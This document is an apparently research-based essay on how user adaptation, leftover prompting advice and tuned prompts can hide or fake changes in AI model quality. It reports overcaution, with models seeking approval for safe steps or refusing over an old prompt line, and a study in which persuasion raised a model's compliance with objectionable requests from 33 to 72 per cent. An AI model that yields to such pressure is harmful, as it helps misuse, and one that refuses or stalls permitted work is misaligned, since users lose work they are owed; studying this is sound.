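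The same problem weakens another of Lin's conclusions. In 96.5 per cent of the pairs, the new prompt and the new model each moved the picture in the same direction, and Lin concludes that better models and better prompts usually reinforce each other. But a change of subject would also move the picture in that direction, and its effect could be much larger than that of dropping a word like "realistic". The word counts are better evidence of how users adapted.

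### The same split for a downgrade

Suppose a company replaces a model with a weaker one. The change that people observe still has two parts:

observed change = model effect with the old prompts + prompting effect

Users' rewording masks a loss when the model effect is negative and the prompting effect is positive and nearly as large. If the prompting effect is larger, the results improve.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) derives a more general version of this split, in which users may change their tasks as well as their wording. The paper uses it to explain why two common ways of comparing models can disagree. A replay of old prompts measures only the model effect. In an A/B test, a company gives each version to a random group of live users, who adapt to the version they get, so the test measures the sum of both effects. If users' adaptation masks a loss, a replay would find it but an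 A/B test could miss it.

Li also gives a limit on how much users' adaptation can hide. The prompting effect can't be larger than the share of prompts that change type, multiplied by the gap between the new version's best and worst success rates across types. Suppose a replay shows the success rate falling by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that a fifth of the prompts change type, and that the new version succeeds at 90 per cent of the easiest type and 40 per cent of the hardest. Adaptation can then offset at most a fifth of 50, or 10 points, so at least 5 points of the loss will still show. The limit holds only if all prompts within a type have the same chance of success. If a plain request and a carefully reworded one count as the same type, the limit will be too low.

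### How a loss can move into the user's time

Quality scores also leave out how hard the user worked. Jahani and colleagues include effort in a simple function:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity to turn a prompt into a good result, s is the user's skill and x is the effort spent on prompts. Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1 as effort grows, with each extra bit of effort adding less than the last. Effort has a cost of k per unit, and the user chooses the amount that makes Q − kx as large as possible:

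x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Take a cost of k = 0.01 and a downgrade that reduces θs from 0.8 to 0.5.

| | Old version | New version, same effort | New version, new effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (x) | 5.48 | 5.48 | 7.82 |
| Quality (Q) | 0.988 | 0.935 | 0.980 |
| Cost of effort (kx) | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| Quality minus cost | 0.933 | 0.881 | 0.902 |

If the user changes nothing, quality falls from 0.988 to 0.935. When the user instead adjusts how hard they work, effort rises by 43 per cent and quality recovers to 0.980. Rewording then hides about 86 per cent of the loss in quality, and a company that checked only the finished results would see almost no change. The user is still clearly worse off, and about three quarters of their loss is extra effort, which doesn't appear in the results.

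This example relies on people working harder when the model is weaker. In their preprint, Jahani and colleagues wrote that the best amount of effort instead rises as the model improves. Their formula gives that result only when θs/k is below e (about 2.72). Above e, the best amount of effort falls as the model improves. They also assume that k is close to zero, which makes θs/k large, so effort normally falls. The published version says only that effort "may change".

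The reason is that a good model soon gets close to a perfect result, after which more work brings little benefit. At the turning point, the user's chosen effort produces a quality of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Users who normally get better results than that will work harder when the model gets slightly weaker.

Below the turning point, users make the loss worse by putting in less effort. If θs falls from 0.03 to 0.015, quality would drop from 0.67 to 0.42 with the same effort. But each bit of effort now improves quality so little that the user puts in 26 per cent less, and quality drops to 0.33. If θs falls below k, even the first bit of effort isn't worthwhile, and the user stops asking.

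The function also assumes that enough effort can get a nearly perfect result from any model, which is plausible only if the model still has the capability.

For open-ended tasks, Jahani and colleagues use a different function, Q = log(1 + (θ + s)x), in which quality has no upper limit. The best amount of effort is then 1/k − 1/(θ + s), which falls only slightly when the model gets weaker. With k = 0.01, a drop in θ + s from 1.8 to 1.5 reduces the best effort by about 0.1 per cent. The user keeps working until further improvement isn't worth the effort, and this happens at almost the same point with either model, so nearly all of the loss appears as a lower-quality result.

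### Do people work harder for a weaker model?

In the DALL-E experiments, people wrote shorter prompts for the weaker model. If prompt length is a fair measure of effort, this is the opposite of what the first function predicts for a task with a fixed target.

The copying task results can also be reversed, as if users had moved from DALL-E 3 to DALL-E 2. If users had kept their DALL-E 3 prompts, quality would have fallen by about 0.0144. Switching to the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2 would have lowered it by another 0.0020, a difference that could be chance. Rewording would have hidden none of this loss, although it produced about half the gain from the upgrade. The logo results, reversed in the same way, also show no masking. The effect of prompting in an upgrade is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in a downgrade.

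However, the experiments gave people little chance to make up for a weaker model. Everyone had the same time limit, and the researchers analysed only each person's first ten prompts, so the main results leave out anyone's success in matching a DALL-E 3 picture on the 20th attempt. The participants with DALL-E 2 also didn't know what DALL-E 3 could have done. Someone who had just lost the better model might have kept trying longer.

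In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a work task and either one of 13 language models or no model, and let them take as long as they needed. Other professionals graded the results out of 7. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, the weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 when working alone, and the strongest scored between 5 and 6 or slightly higher. But when people worked with a model, their average grade was about 4.35, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

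However, each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took on these tasks by 10.7 per cent. By that estimate, someone who had to go back to a model from a year earlier would produce work of about the same quality but take about 12 per cent longer. A manager who saw only the finished reports wouldn't notice that the model had got worse.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that effort can hide a weaker model, but it has weaknesses. Merali compared quality with the computing power behind each model, but he found a clear time saving when he compared models by release date. When he compared time with computing power, the saving could have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.31). With only about 40 people per model, he could also have missed a small change in quality.

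Effort can't explain the results for the strongest models either. People who used them handed in worse work than the models produced alone. Their work might have stayed just as good if they had lost the model, because they had never made full use of it. That would also hide the loss, but without anyone working harder.

An earlier experiment, also reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, they finished 12.3 per cent faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7. Translators with weaker models took longer and produced worse work, so their effort hid at most part of the difference. Those who had been slower on a first task without AI saved 21.1 per cent of their time for each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 per cent for the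 faster ones. If a downgrade has the reverse effect, most of the extra work would fall on the slower translators.

Neither experiment shows how much of the extra time went into rewording. People could also have corrected the model's answers by hand or done more of the task themselves. Which of these they did doesn't matter to someone who sees only the finished work, but it matters to anyone searching prompts for masked losses, because a user who fixes a bad paragraph in a word processor leaves no trace in the chat.

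### When can rewording work?

Rewording a prompt doesn't always help. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), developers tried question-answering prompts written for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. They adapted the prompts by hand and with an automatic tool, but neither method clearly beat the original. The automatically written prompts made the model say more often that it didn't know. This reduced errors on the developers' own basic test, but accuracy fell on another. In the passage-grading study by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, a different set of instructions removed the apparent decline in GPT-5 Mini, but the researchers wrote those instructions, and an ordinary user might not have found them.

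Users also have to be willing to try new wording. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines about 140,000 chats from nearly 8,000 people. Most people settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of chats and kept using them. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again, which suggests a new version can break the habit. But they had chosen GPT-4 from a separate page, so they knew the model was different. People who don't know about an update may take longer to change their habits. The study also covered only the first message in each chat, so it would have missed anyone who asked again after a bad answer.

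Users' effort is most likely to hide a loss when they know what a good result looks like and can keep trying until they get it. A programmer can keep asking for a fix until the program passes its tests. An office worker can correct a table until the totals match the accounts. Both will finish with the same result as they did with the earlier version, and the loss will show only in how many attempts they made or how long they took.

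A weaker model is more likely to produce a visibly worse result when the user has a fixed deadline but no fixed standard of quality. A designer with an hour to make a logo will probably use the whole hour with either model and end up with a worse logo from the weaker one. Users also can't work around mistakes they don't notice. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they don't speak has no reason to ask again when it contains a mistake, so the mistake stays in the text, where a fluent reader could find it.

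None of these studies followed users through a real downgrade. Participants in the experiments used only the model they were given, and the Midjourney and GPT-4 users had moved to a more capable one. So it is still unknown how long people who lose a better model keep trying to get the old results back, and how many succeed.

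## What do people stop asking for after a model fails them?

If rewording a request doesn't work, people may stop making it. They may also give up on similar requests that would have worked, because nobody can try everything a machine can do and people take one failure as a sign of others. Years before ChatGPT, early speech recognisers and voice assistants failed often enough for researchers to see how users reacted.

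### What users of voice assistants gave up

When a computer misrecognised their speech, people in the 1990s tended to over-articulate, speaking slowly and stressing each sound. Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1996) studied this in *Modeling hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution*, using a simulated system whose error rates they controlled. Recognisers often make more errors on over-articulated speech, so this response could cause further failures. However, *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections* describes a commercial recogniser that did slightly better with such speech. People in that experiment over-articulated even before the first error, so they probably expected errors from the start.

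According to *Linguistic adaptations during spoken and multimodal error resolution*, if errors continued, people changed their words and switched between speaking and writing with a pen. Someone who wrote down a name that the computer kept mishearing would finish the task, but anyone reading a log of spoken requests would see only that they had stopped saying the name.

Voice assistants on phones gave people many more things to ask for, and so more requests to abandon. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) reports interviews with 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Most had made up their minds about an assistant after it failed at an important task between two and six times. One user, Allan, tried several times to get Siri to book cinema tickets, then stopped asking and used it "only where I know I'm going to get a reasonably reliable result". Others used their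 assistant only for very basic tasks such as setting reminders.

Some users avoided certain requests without ever trying them. One woman was sure Siri would call the wrong person and embarrass her, so she never asked it to make a call, and a record of failed calls would not include her.

People with less technical knowledge expected more at first. When a task failed, they were more likely to decide that the assistant couldn't learn, and they tried fewer new things afterwards. Those with more technical knowledge tended to keep trying different commands until one worked. The less technical users were also more likely to blame themselves. A user who thinks they chose the wrong words has little reason to complain, so the company may never hear about the failure.

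Users who knew about a software update said voice recognition had improved, but they were often unsure whether they were imagining it. Someone who had stopped asking for cinema tickets would have had even less evidence for judging whether the assistant had improved.

These are the recollections of 14 people, so they can't show how common the pattern was. Luger and Sellen also recruited only regular users, which left out anyone who had given up on the assistant altogether. Allan may have been right about Siri. Giving up on a task is sensible while the assistant can't do it, and users lose out only if a later version can.

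### How far does one failure spread?

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people infer from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including arithmetic, law and moral philosophy.

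Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimates, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that seemed likely to. They then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT ranked the first one higher about 81 per cent of the time.

Across 10,000 random pairs, this predictor gave an average chance of 46 per cent that someone would change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer, and 32 per cent after a right one. Failures on easy questions seemed to affect expectations about the widest range of other questions. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer would. An update that breaks something simple could therefore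 discourage people from making harder requests that the new version handles well.

People can also expect too much. To describe this, Vafa and colleagues weight a model's results by what people choose to ask:

success in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the share of requests that are question x when people use model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. The researchers imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The first succeeds every time if people use it only for arithmetic, while the second fails a third of the time if people use it equally for all three subjects, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

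To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

For each question, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the chance people gave it of being right. A larger α puts more weight on foreseeing mistakes. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the average that perfect predictions would have earned. GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569, with α = 1, which suits someone who relies on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest, at 0.379, with α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure the model is right before relying on it. Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored lowest with α = 1, at 0.466, and highest with α = 99, at 0.392.

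Vafa and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that stronger models can do worse where mistakes are costly. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The results imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on those questions, with only a small gap between the models. People were slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes, but they could still have met fewer of them, because GPT-4 gets no credit in the score for making fewer mistakes. These expectations also came from the trained predictor, after a single example, not from people who had used either model for weeks.

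### When an update breaks what users have learned

People get a better sense of when to trust a system as they use it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) calls this a mental model of the system's reliability. In its simplest form, it sorts every request into "trust" or "don't trust". A good mental model improves the results people and the system achieve together, but an update can suddenly make it wrong.

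Suppose a lawyer has 100 contracts to review, 70 standard and 30 unusual. The old version of an AI model gets all the standard contracts right but only 10 of the unusual ones. The lawyer has learned this and reviews the unusual ones by hand, so no mistakes get through. The new version gets 63 of the standard contracts and 27 of the unusual ones right, which raises its accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. If the lawyer's habits stay the same, seven mistakes now get through. The lawyer also keeps reviewing 30 contracts by hand, although the new version could handle 27 of them.

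If the lawyer then finds one of the seven mistakes, they may stop giving the model any contracts. The company would see that the model is more accurate but the lawyer uses it less.

Developers can train a new version to stay close to the old one, but this lowers accuracy, as Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*. They adjusted the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some people. Their method requires knowing what each person relies on, which is hard to learn once that person has stopped asking for it.

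### Why people abandon a better forecaster

Seeing a model make mistakes can lead people to stop using it, even when it does better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people made forecasts and then chose whether to stake a bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In one study, participants predicted how well business students would do compared with their classmates. Before choosing, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither.

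The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People who compared their own forecasts for the business students with the model's were off by about 27 percentile points, while the model was off by about 23. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen neither set of forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors had little effect on people's confidence in themselves.

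In another task, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. Many still preferred their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

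The choice was all or nothing, whereas chatbot users can keep making the requests that work and drop the rest. They can also change the prompt or edit the answer, which may make them more forgiving. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Do chatbot users narrow their requests over time?

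If failures regularly drove people away from whole kinds of request, the mix of each person's requests should change over the months. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, leaving out anyone who had used it in the previous three months. Individuals changed very little, though their messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex and they moved somewhat from exploring new uses towards repeating familiar ones.

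The users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did. Simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent of tasks, while more involved research rose from 13 to 19 per cent. Hicke and Tomlinson found that this shift came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Anyone looking only at the totals might have thought that people had given up on simple questions.

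This is some evidence against a widespread retreat, but it can't rule out smaller ones. The researchers sorted conversations into nine purposes and 30 subjects, so a person who stopped asking for train times but kept asking for football scores would still be counted as looking up facts. Many people may also have dropped requests in their first few chats, before they had any habits to compare with.

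The move towards familiar uses could be a retreat after failure, but it could also mean that people had found what they needed. Zhu and colleagues found in chat logs that people who tried more varied wording early on kept using the chatbot for longer. Experimenting may have helped them find what worked, or keen users may both experiment more and stay longer. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection that, according to Hicke and Tomlinson, contains far too many heavy users to represent the public. Both studies still found that habits persist. If so, people who stop asking for something after a failure may not try again when a later version can do it.

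### How dropped requests improve the success rate

Suppose people make 100 requests, 10 of which need a particular ability, and the old version succeeds on 90 per cent of each kind of request. An update reduces success on those 10 to 30 per cent and leaves the rest unchanged. Overall success falls to 84 per cent, and users respond by no longer making eight of those 10 requests.

| | Requests | Average successes | Success rate |
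|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 90.0 | 90.0% |
| After the update, same requests | 100 | 84.0 | 84.0% |
| Users drop 8 of the 10 affected requests | 92 | 81.6 | 88.7% |
| Users also drop 5 similar requests that work as before | 87 | 77.1 | 88.6% |

When people stop asking for what the new version fails at, the success rate recovers most of its fall, although nobody has repaired anything. If they also give up five requests that the new version handles as well as the old one did, the rate hardly changes, so it doesn't show how far the failure has spread.

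The success rate can even rise above its starting level, because users are more likely to keep making the requests that still work. If the two that remain always succeed, 83 of 92 requests succeed, or 90.2 per cent.

The number of successes does fall, but user growth can hide the drop. If the service gains 10 per cent more users who behave like the existing ones, the third row becomes about 101 requests and 90 successes. The company would see nearly the same totals as before the update.

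A company could correct for the missing requests by weighting each kind of request by its old share of the total. In the third row, this brings the rate back down to 84 per cent. But the company would have to sort requests finely enough to separate the affected kind, and would need enough of those requests left to measure. The correction also fails if only the easy requests of that kind remain. If the two remaining requests always succeed, the corrected rate is 91 per cent rather than 84. Once people stop making such requests altogether, the ability is disused and the records contain nothing to correct.

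### What large usage studies can show

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the largest published study of chatbot use. It covers ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly users. Technical help fell from 12 to 5 per cent of use, according to one summary of the study, eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025). Another summary, eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), reports that technical help was also among the lowest-rated uses. At first sight, people seem to have stopped asking for technical help because it didn't work.

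But a share can fall while the number of requests rises. If total use grew more than 2.4 times over the same period, people asked for technical help more often than before. Programmers may also have moved to tools made for coding. Writing's share fell too, from 36 to 24 per cent, although writing wasn't among the lowest-rated uses.

Good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025. Better models would produce this result, but so would users who had stopped making the requests that failed, because those requests would no longer add bad ratings.

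OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of people who joined at the same time became more active, which the company attributes to better models and new uses. This makes it unlikely that most users were giving up on ChatGPT as a whole. But the increase doesn't show what users stopped asking for, since someone who stops asking for three translations a week and starts asking for 20 recipes still counts as more active.

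Requests can also disappear for reasons unrelated to failure. In its March report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) gives three. Coding made up less of the use of its chat website partly because programmers were moving to Claude Code, a better tool for coding. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. An influx of more casual users raised the share of personal requests. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives a clearer example of requests falling because users needed less help. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on 16 April, the day after the US filing deadline.

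A company can check for these explanations. If people have moved to a better tool, use of that tool should rise. Seasonal requests should return the next year. If the user base has changed, the decline should shrink or disappear when the company follows the same people over time. If the model has lost an ability, there should be a burst of failed attempts soon after an update, then fewer requests from the people who made them. Published figures that add up many people's conversations by topic can't show this sequence.

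Comparing new and long-standing users doesn't show what people stop asking for. People who had started using Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when both groups were doing the same narrow kinds of task. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use the model better, but notes that it can't see those who joined and then left.

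A gap of this size could appear simply because some users leave. If half of new users succeed 80 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent, the average is 70 per cent. If half of the less successful group then leave, the average among those who remain rises to 73.3 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Long-standing users may also have stopped making the requests that failed, even within the same kind of task.

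Surveys can capture some of what usage records miss. In the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their use. Respondents said that AI could do more of their work than the company's records for their occupations would suggest. People evidently skip many requests they believe would succeed, so a missing request is weak evidence that someone has given up on it. Asking people which requests they have dropped, and why, would be more direct. But Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks, and a survey with the same rule would miss many of the people who had given up the most.

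## Is common prompting advice a record of limits that no longer exist?

Many users get all their workarounds from colleagues or articles, and keep adding phrases such as "think step by step" or "you are a world-class physicist" to their prompts. Some of these phrases compensated for a real weakness in the models of the time. If a later version no longer has that weakness, the phrase is at best unnecessary, and it can mislead anyone who uses it to compare the new version with the old one.

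### Does "think step by step" still help?

Early language models tended to answer straight away, which made them poorly suited to problems with several steps. A model writes its text one piece at a time, so if it gives the answer first, it has nowhere to write the intermediate results. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, recounts how researchers first got round this by showing models examples with the reasoning written out. Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that the sentence "Let's think step by step" worked without any examples. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, it raised one GPT-3 model's score from about 10 to 41 per cent.

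Later models gained less. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) reports that on logic games from the entrance exam for American law schools, the best prompts with worked examples raised GPT-3.5's score from 23 to just over 28 per cent but didn't improve GPT-4's. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added the famous sentence to GPT-4's prompts. The model sometimes gave reasons before its score, sometimes after it, and sometimes not at all. Even when the researchers required it to give reasons first, GPT-4 did worse than with the plain prompt.

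Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School have tested several pieces of popular advice in their Prompting Science Reports, which began in 2025. When they tested step-by-step prompting, they separated ordinary models from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, the ordinary models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20 to 80 per cent longer.

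A model with a higher average score can still be less useful if its answers vary more. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong. With the phrase added, it gets each of the first 60 right 90 per cent of the time and each of the other 40 right 30 per cent of the time. Its average rises from 60 to 66, but users can no longer fully rely on it for any of the questions.

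A user who adds the phrase to a reasoning model's prompt is mostly asking for work the model would have done anyway. With the phrase, an answer that took 30 seconds would take 36 to 54 seconds, and a user who kept using it after switching from an older model might conclude that the new one was slow.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning can still help a stronger model, but the effect varies. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that step-by-step prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them. With those prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. Anthropic's guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, now presents asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when the model's built-in thinking is off.

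### Roles, manners, tips and threats

The idea of giving a model an expert role dates from models that merely continued a text. If the text began with a physicist introducing herself, good physics was more likely to follow. Wharton Generative AI Labs found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that an expert from the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Roles such as a layperson or a toddler often lowered it too. So a role affects the answers, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

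Roles may still be useful for other things. Anthropic recommends a one-sentence role to set a model's behaviour and tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* notes that role definitions, "once dismissed as outdated", are back at the top of OpenAI's recommended prompt structure.

The weakness that politeness was supposed to fix is harder to identify. In their first report, the Wharton researchers found that polite wording helped on some questions and hurt on others. The early evidence for offering models tips was also weak. In December 2023 an X user offered GPT-4 imaginary money and got slightly longer answers, which were not necessarily better. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

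The Wharton team tried offering models tips and threatening them on hard benchmarks, and found no significant improvement overall. Results on single questions sometimes changed a lot, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. The advice to use tips and threats therefore seems never to have worked on average, rather than to have become outdated, although tests on newer models can't show how a threat affected a model from 2023.

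Social pressure can change whether a model complies with a request, which is different from how accurately it answers. In another study from the same lab, GPT-4o mini complied with 33 per cent of objectionable requests in the control condition and 72 per cent when the researchers used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. A user who gets an answer by pleading may have overcome a refusal, but could easily think the pleading made the model cleverer.

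### Repetition, emphasis and small pieces

Repeating instructions compensated for a clearer weakness. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar writes that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repetition and were more likely to follow instructions near the end of a long prompt than near the start. Claude Code's hidden instructions therefore covered some of its tools twice, but Anthropic has since deleted the repeats. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to state each instruction once, because repeating "ask first" can make the model seek approval for steps that are safe and expected.

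The advice to emphasize instructions has also become outdated for some models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt says "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", and suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. But *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, which describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, reports some sign that capital letters helped the new model.

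Splitting a task into small pieces helped models that lost track of long problems. Khan describes one version, least-to-most prompting, which turns a hard problem into a series of simpler ones that the model solves in order. Anthropic now says its models handle most of this internally. It still recommends splitting when a developer wants to inspect the intermediate results, which is a different purpose from the original one.

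Whether advice is out of date also depends on which current model someone uses. In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), which covers models writing maqamat, a classical Arabic form of rhymed prose, examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o most and made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini. Structured prompts and examples made the weaker open models perform worse. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction between models. According to *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from the newsletter Product Compass, Claude Code still gives Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 the full 2,094 words of rules, but Anthropic has cut the rules for Opus from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. A programmer who removes old instructions for a strong model may need them again after switching to a cheaper one.

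### How a leftover instruction holds a new version back

Khan's experiment shows how an instruction that helps one version can hurt the next. He gave three OpenAI models GSM8K problems on their own, with an instruction to work step by step, and with a set of strict rules. The rules described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and barred it from using common sense or outside knowledge.

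The rules were meant to fix a real fault. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 people, and each bag costs $2, so the right answer is 12 bags for $24. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got nine bags for $18. With the strict rules, it took the wording literally and got the right answer.

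On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88 per cent with the plain request, 93 with step-by-step and 97 with the rules. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.4 per cent with step-by-step and 94.0 with the rules. Khan blames the lower score on the rules making GPT-5 read problems too literally. Someone who always used the rules would have seen the score fall from 97 to 94 per cent and might have decided that GPT-5 was worse at school maths, even though the score with the step-by-step prompt rose from 93 to 96.

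The GPT-4o half of this result is weak because the rules and the step-by-step prompt differed on only four problems. All four favored the same prompt, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The gap on GPT-5 is about 31 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance, but Khan ran each problem only once. He also lists the GPT-5 model as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which version he tested.

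Developers' own guides describe many more cases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, which came out in April 2026 according to Willison (2026), advises starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job. It explains that old prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed more help, and that such detail can now narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical.

Some leftovers would look very much like a lost ability:

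| Leftover instruction | Newer model | What the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | GPT-5.6, which is already briefer than GPT-5.5 | Answers that are too short |
| Check your work before finishing | Claude Opus 5, which does so anyway | Slower and more expensive answers |
| Avoid headings and lists | Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses fewer | Text without the structure it needs |
| Conflicting guidance in old instruction files | GPT-6 Astra, which is more sensitive to such files | Work that stops early |

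Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that telling the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, an instruction descended from "think step by step", can trigger a refusal. Applications can pass refused requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A user of such an application could therefore be judging Fable 5 by answers from Opus 4.8 because of one old sentence in the prompt.

The instruction may also be built into the product, where users can't see it. Claude Code used to include an instruction to write no comments in code by default, because older models' comments were often wrong. A programmer who wanted thorough comments on complex code might have thought a newer model couldn't write them.

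OpenAI reports that leaner hidden instructions improved scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of its internal coding tests, while using 41 to 66 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). It warns that results will vary. Anthropic removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's instructions for its stronger models and measured no loss on its coding tests. This shows that the models didn't need those instructions for the tests, but not that the instructions had been holding them back or were useless for other tasks.

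Both companies also have an interest in advising users to rewrite their prompts, since this treats a bad answer as the prompt's fault. The developers who moved to Nova 2 Lite found that their old prompt transferred "surprisingly well".

### How a tuned prompt props up a weak ability

The opposite mistake is to test a new version only with an elaborate prompt that makes up for its weaknesses. Yu and colleagues' study of passage grading includes an example from the Qwen models. The table shows how often the models' grades exactly matched the human grades on one set of passages with each of the study's two prompts.

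| | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| Job split into questions | 48% | 15% | 56% |

A company that moved from Qwen 2.5 to 3.5 and used only the split version would have seen an improvement and had no reason to suspect that direct grading had got much worse. A company that used the direct request would have thought the whole ability was declining.

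The fall in direct grading may be due to the prompt, which reproduces an approach that other researchers had tried on an early GPT model and may suit some models better than others. Yu and colleagues didn't tune a new prompt for each version, so their results can't show how well Qwen 3.5 could grade with the best direct prompt.

Extra tools can also make up for a weak ability. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. If a later version became worse at reading screenshots, a test that also supplied maps and other game information might not reveal the decline.

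Old prompts are likely to stay in use, because developers often change little else when they change the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined thousands of code changes in which open-source projects replaced a model that its developer was retiring. About 93 per cent replaced the old model's name with the new one, without adding or already having a layer of code that makes models easier to swap. Only 8 per cent of the descriptions of these changes mentioned changing a prompt, and 4.5 per cent mentioned an evaluation. These figures are rough, because programmers don't describe everything they change, and two people who checked a sample judged only 62 per cent of it to be genuine moves away from a retired model.

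### A test that separates the cases

Replaying people's existing prompts on a new version can't show whether the model has lost an ability or only needs new wording. To find out, a tester needs to run the same task on both versions with a plain prompt, a prompt that includes the old workaround, and a prompt newly tuned for the version being tested.

Each version should get its own tuned prompt and the same amount of tuning effort, because tuning only the new one could hide a loss. The plain request and the workaround should be among the candidate prompts, so that the tuned prompt can't do worse than either except by chance. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. If 32 prompts each had a 23 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, the best would typically score about 32 per cent on 100 questions through luck alone.

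The table shows invented success rates, in per cent, for an old version and six possible new ones.

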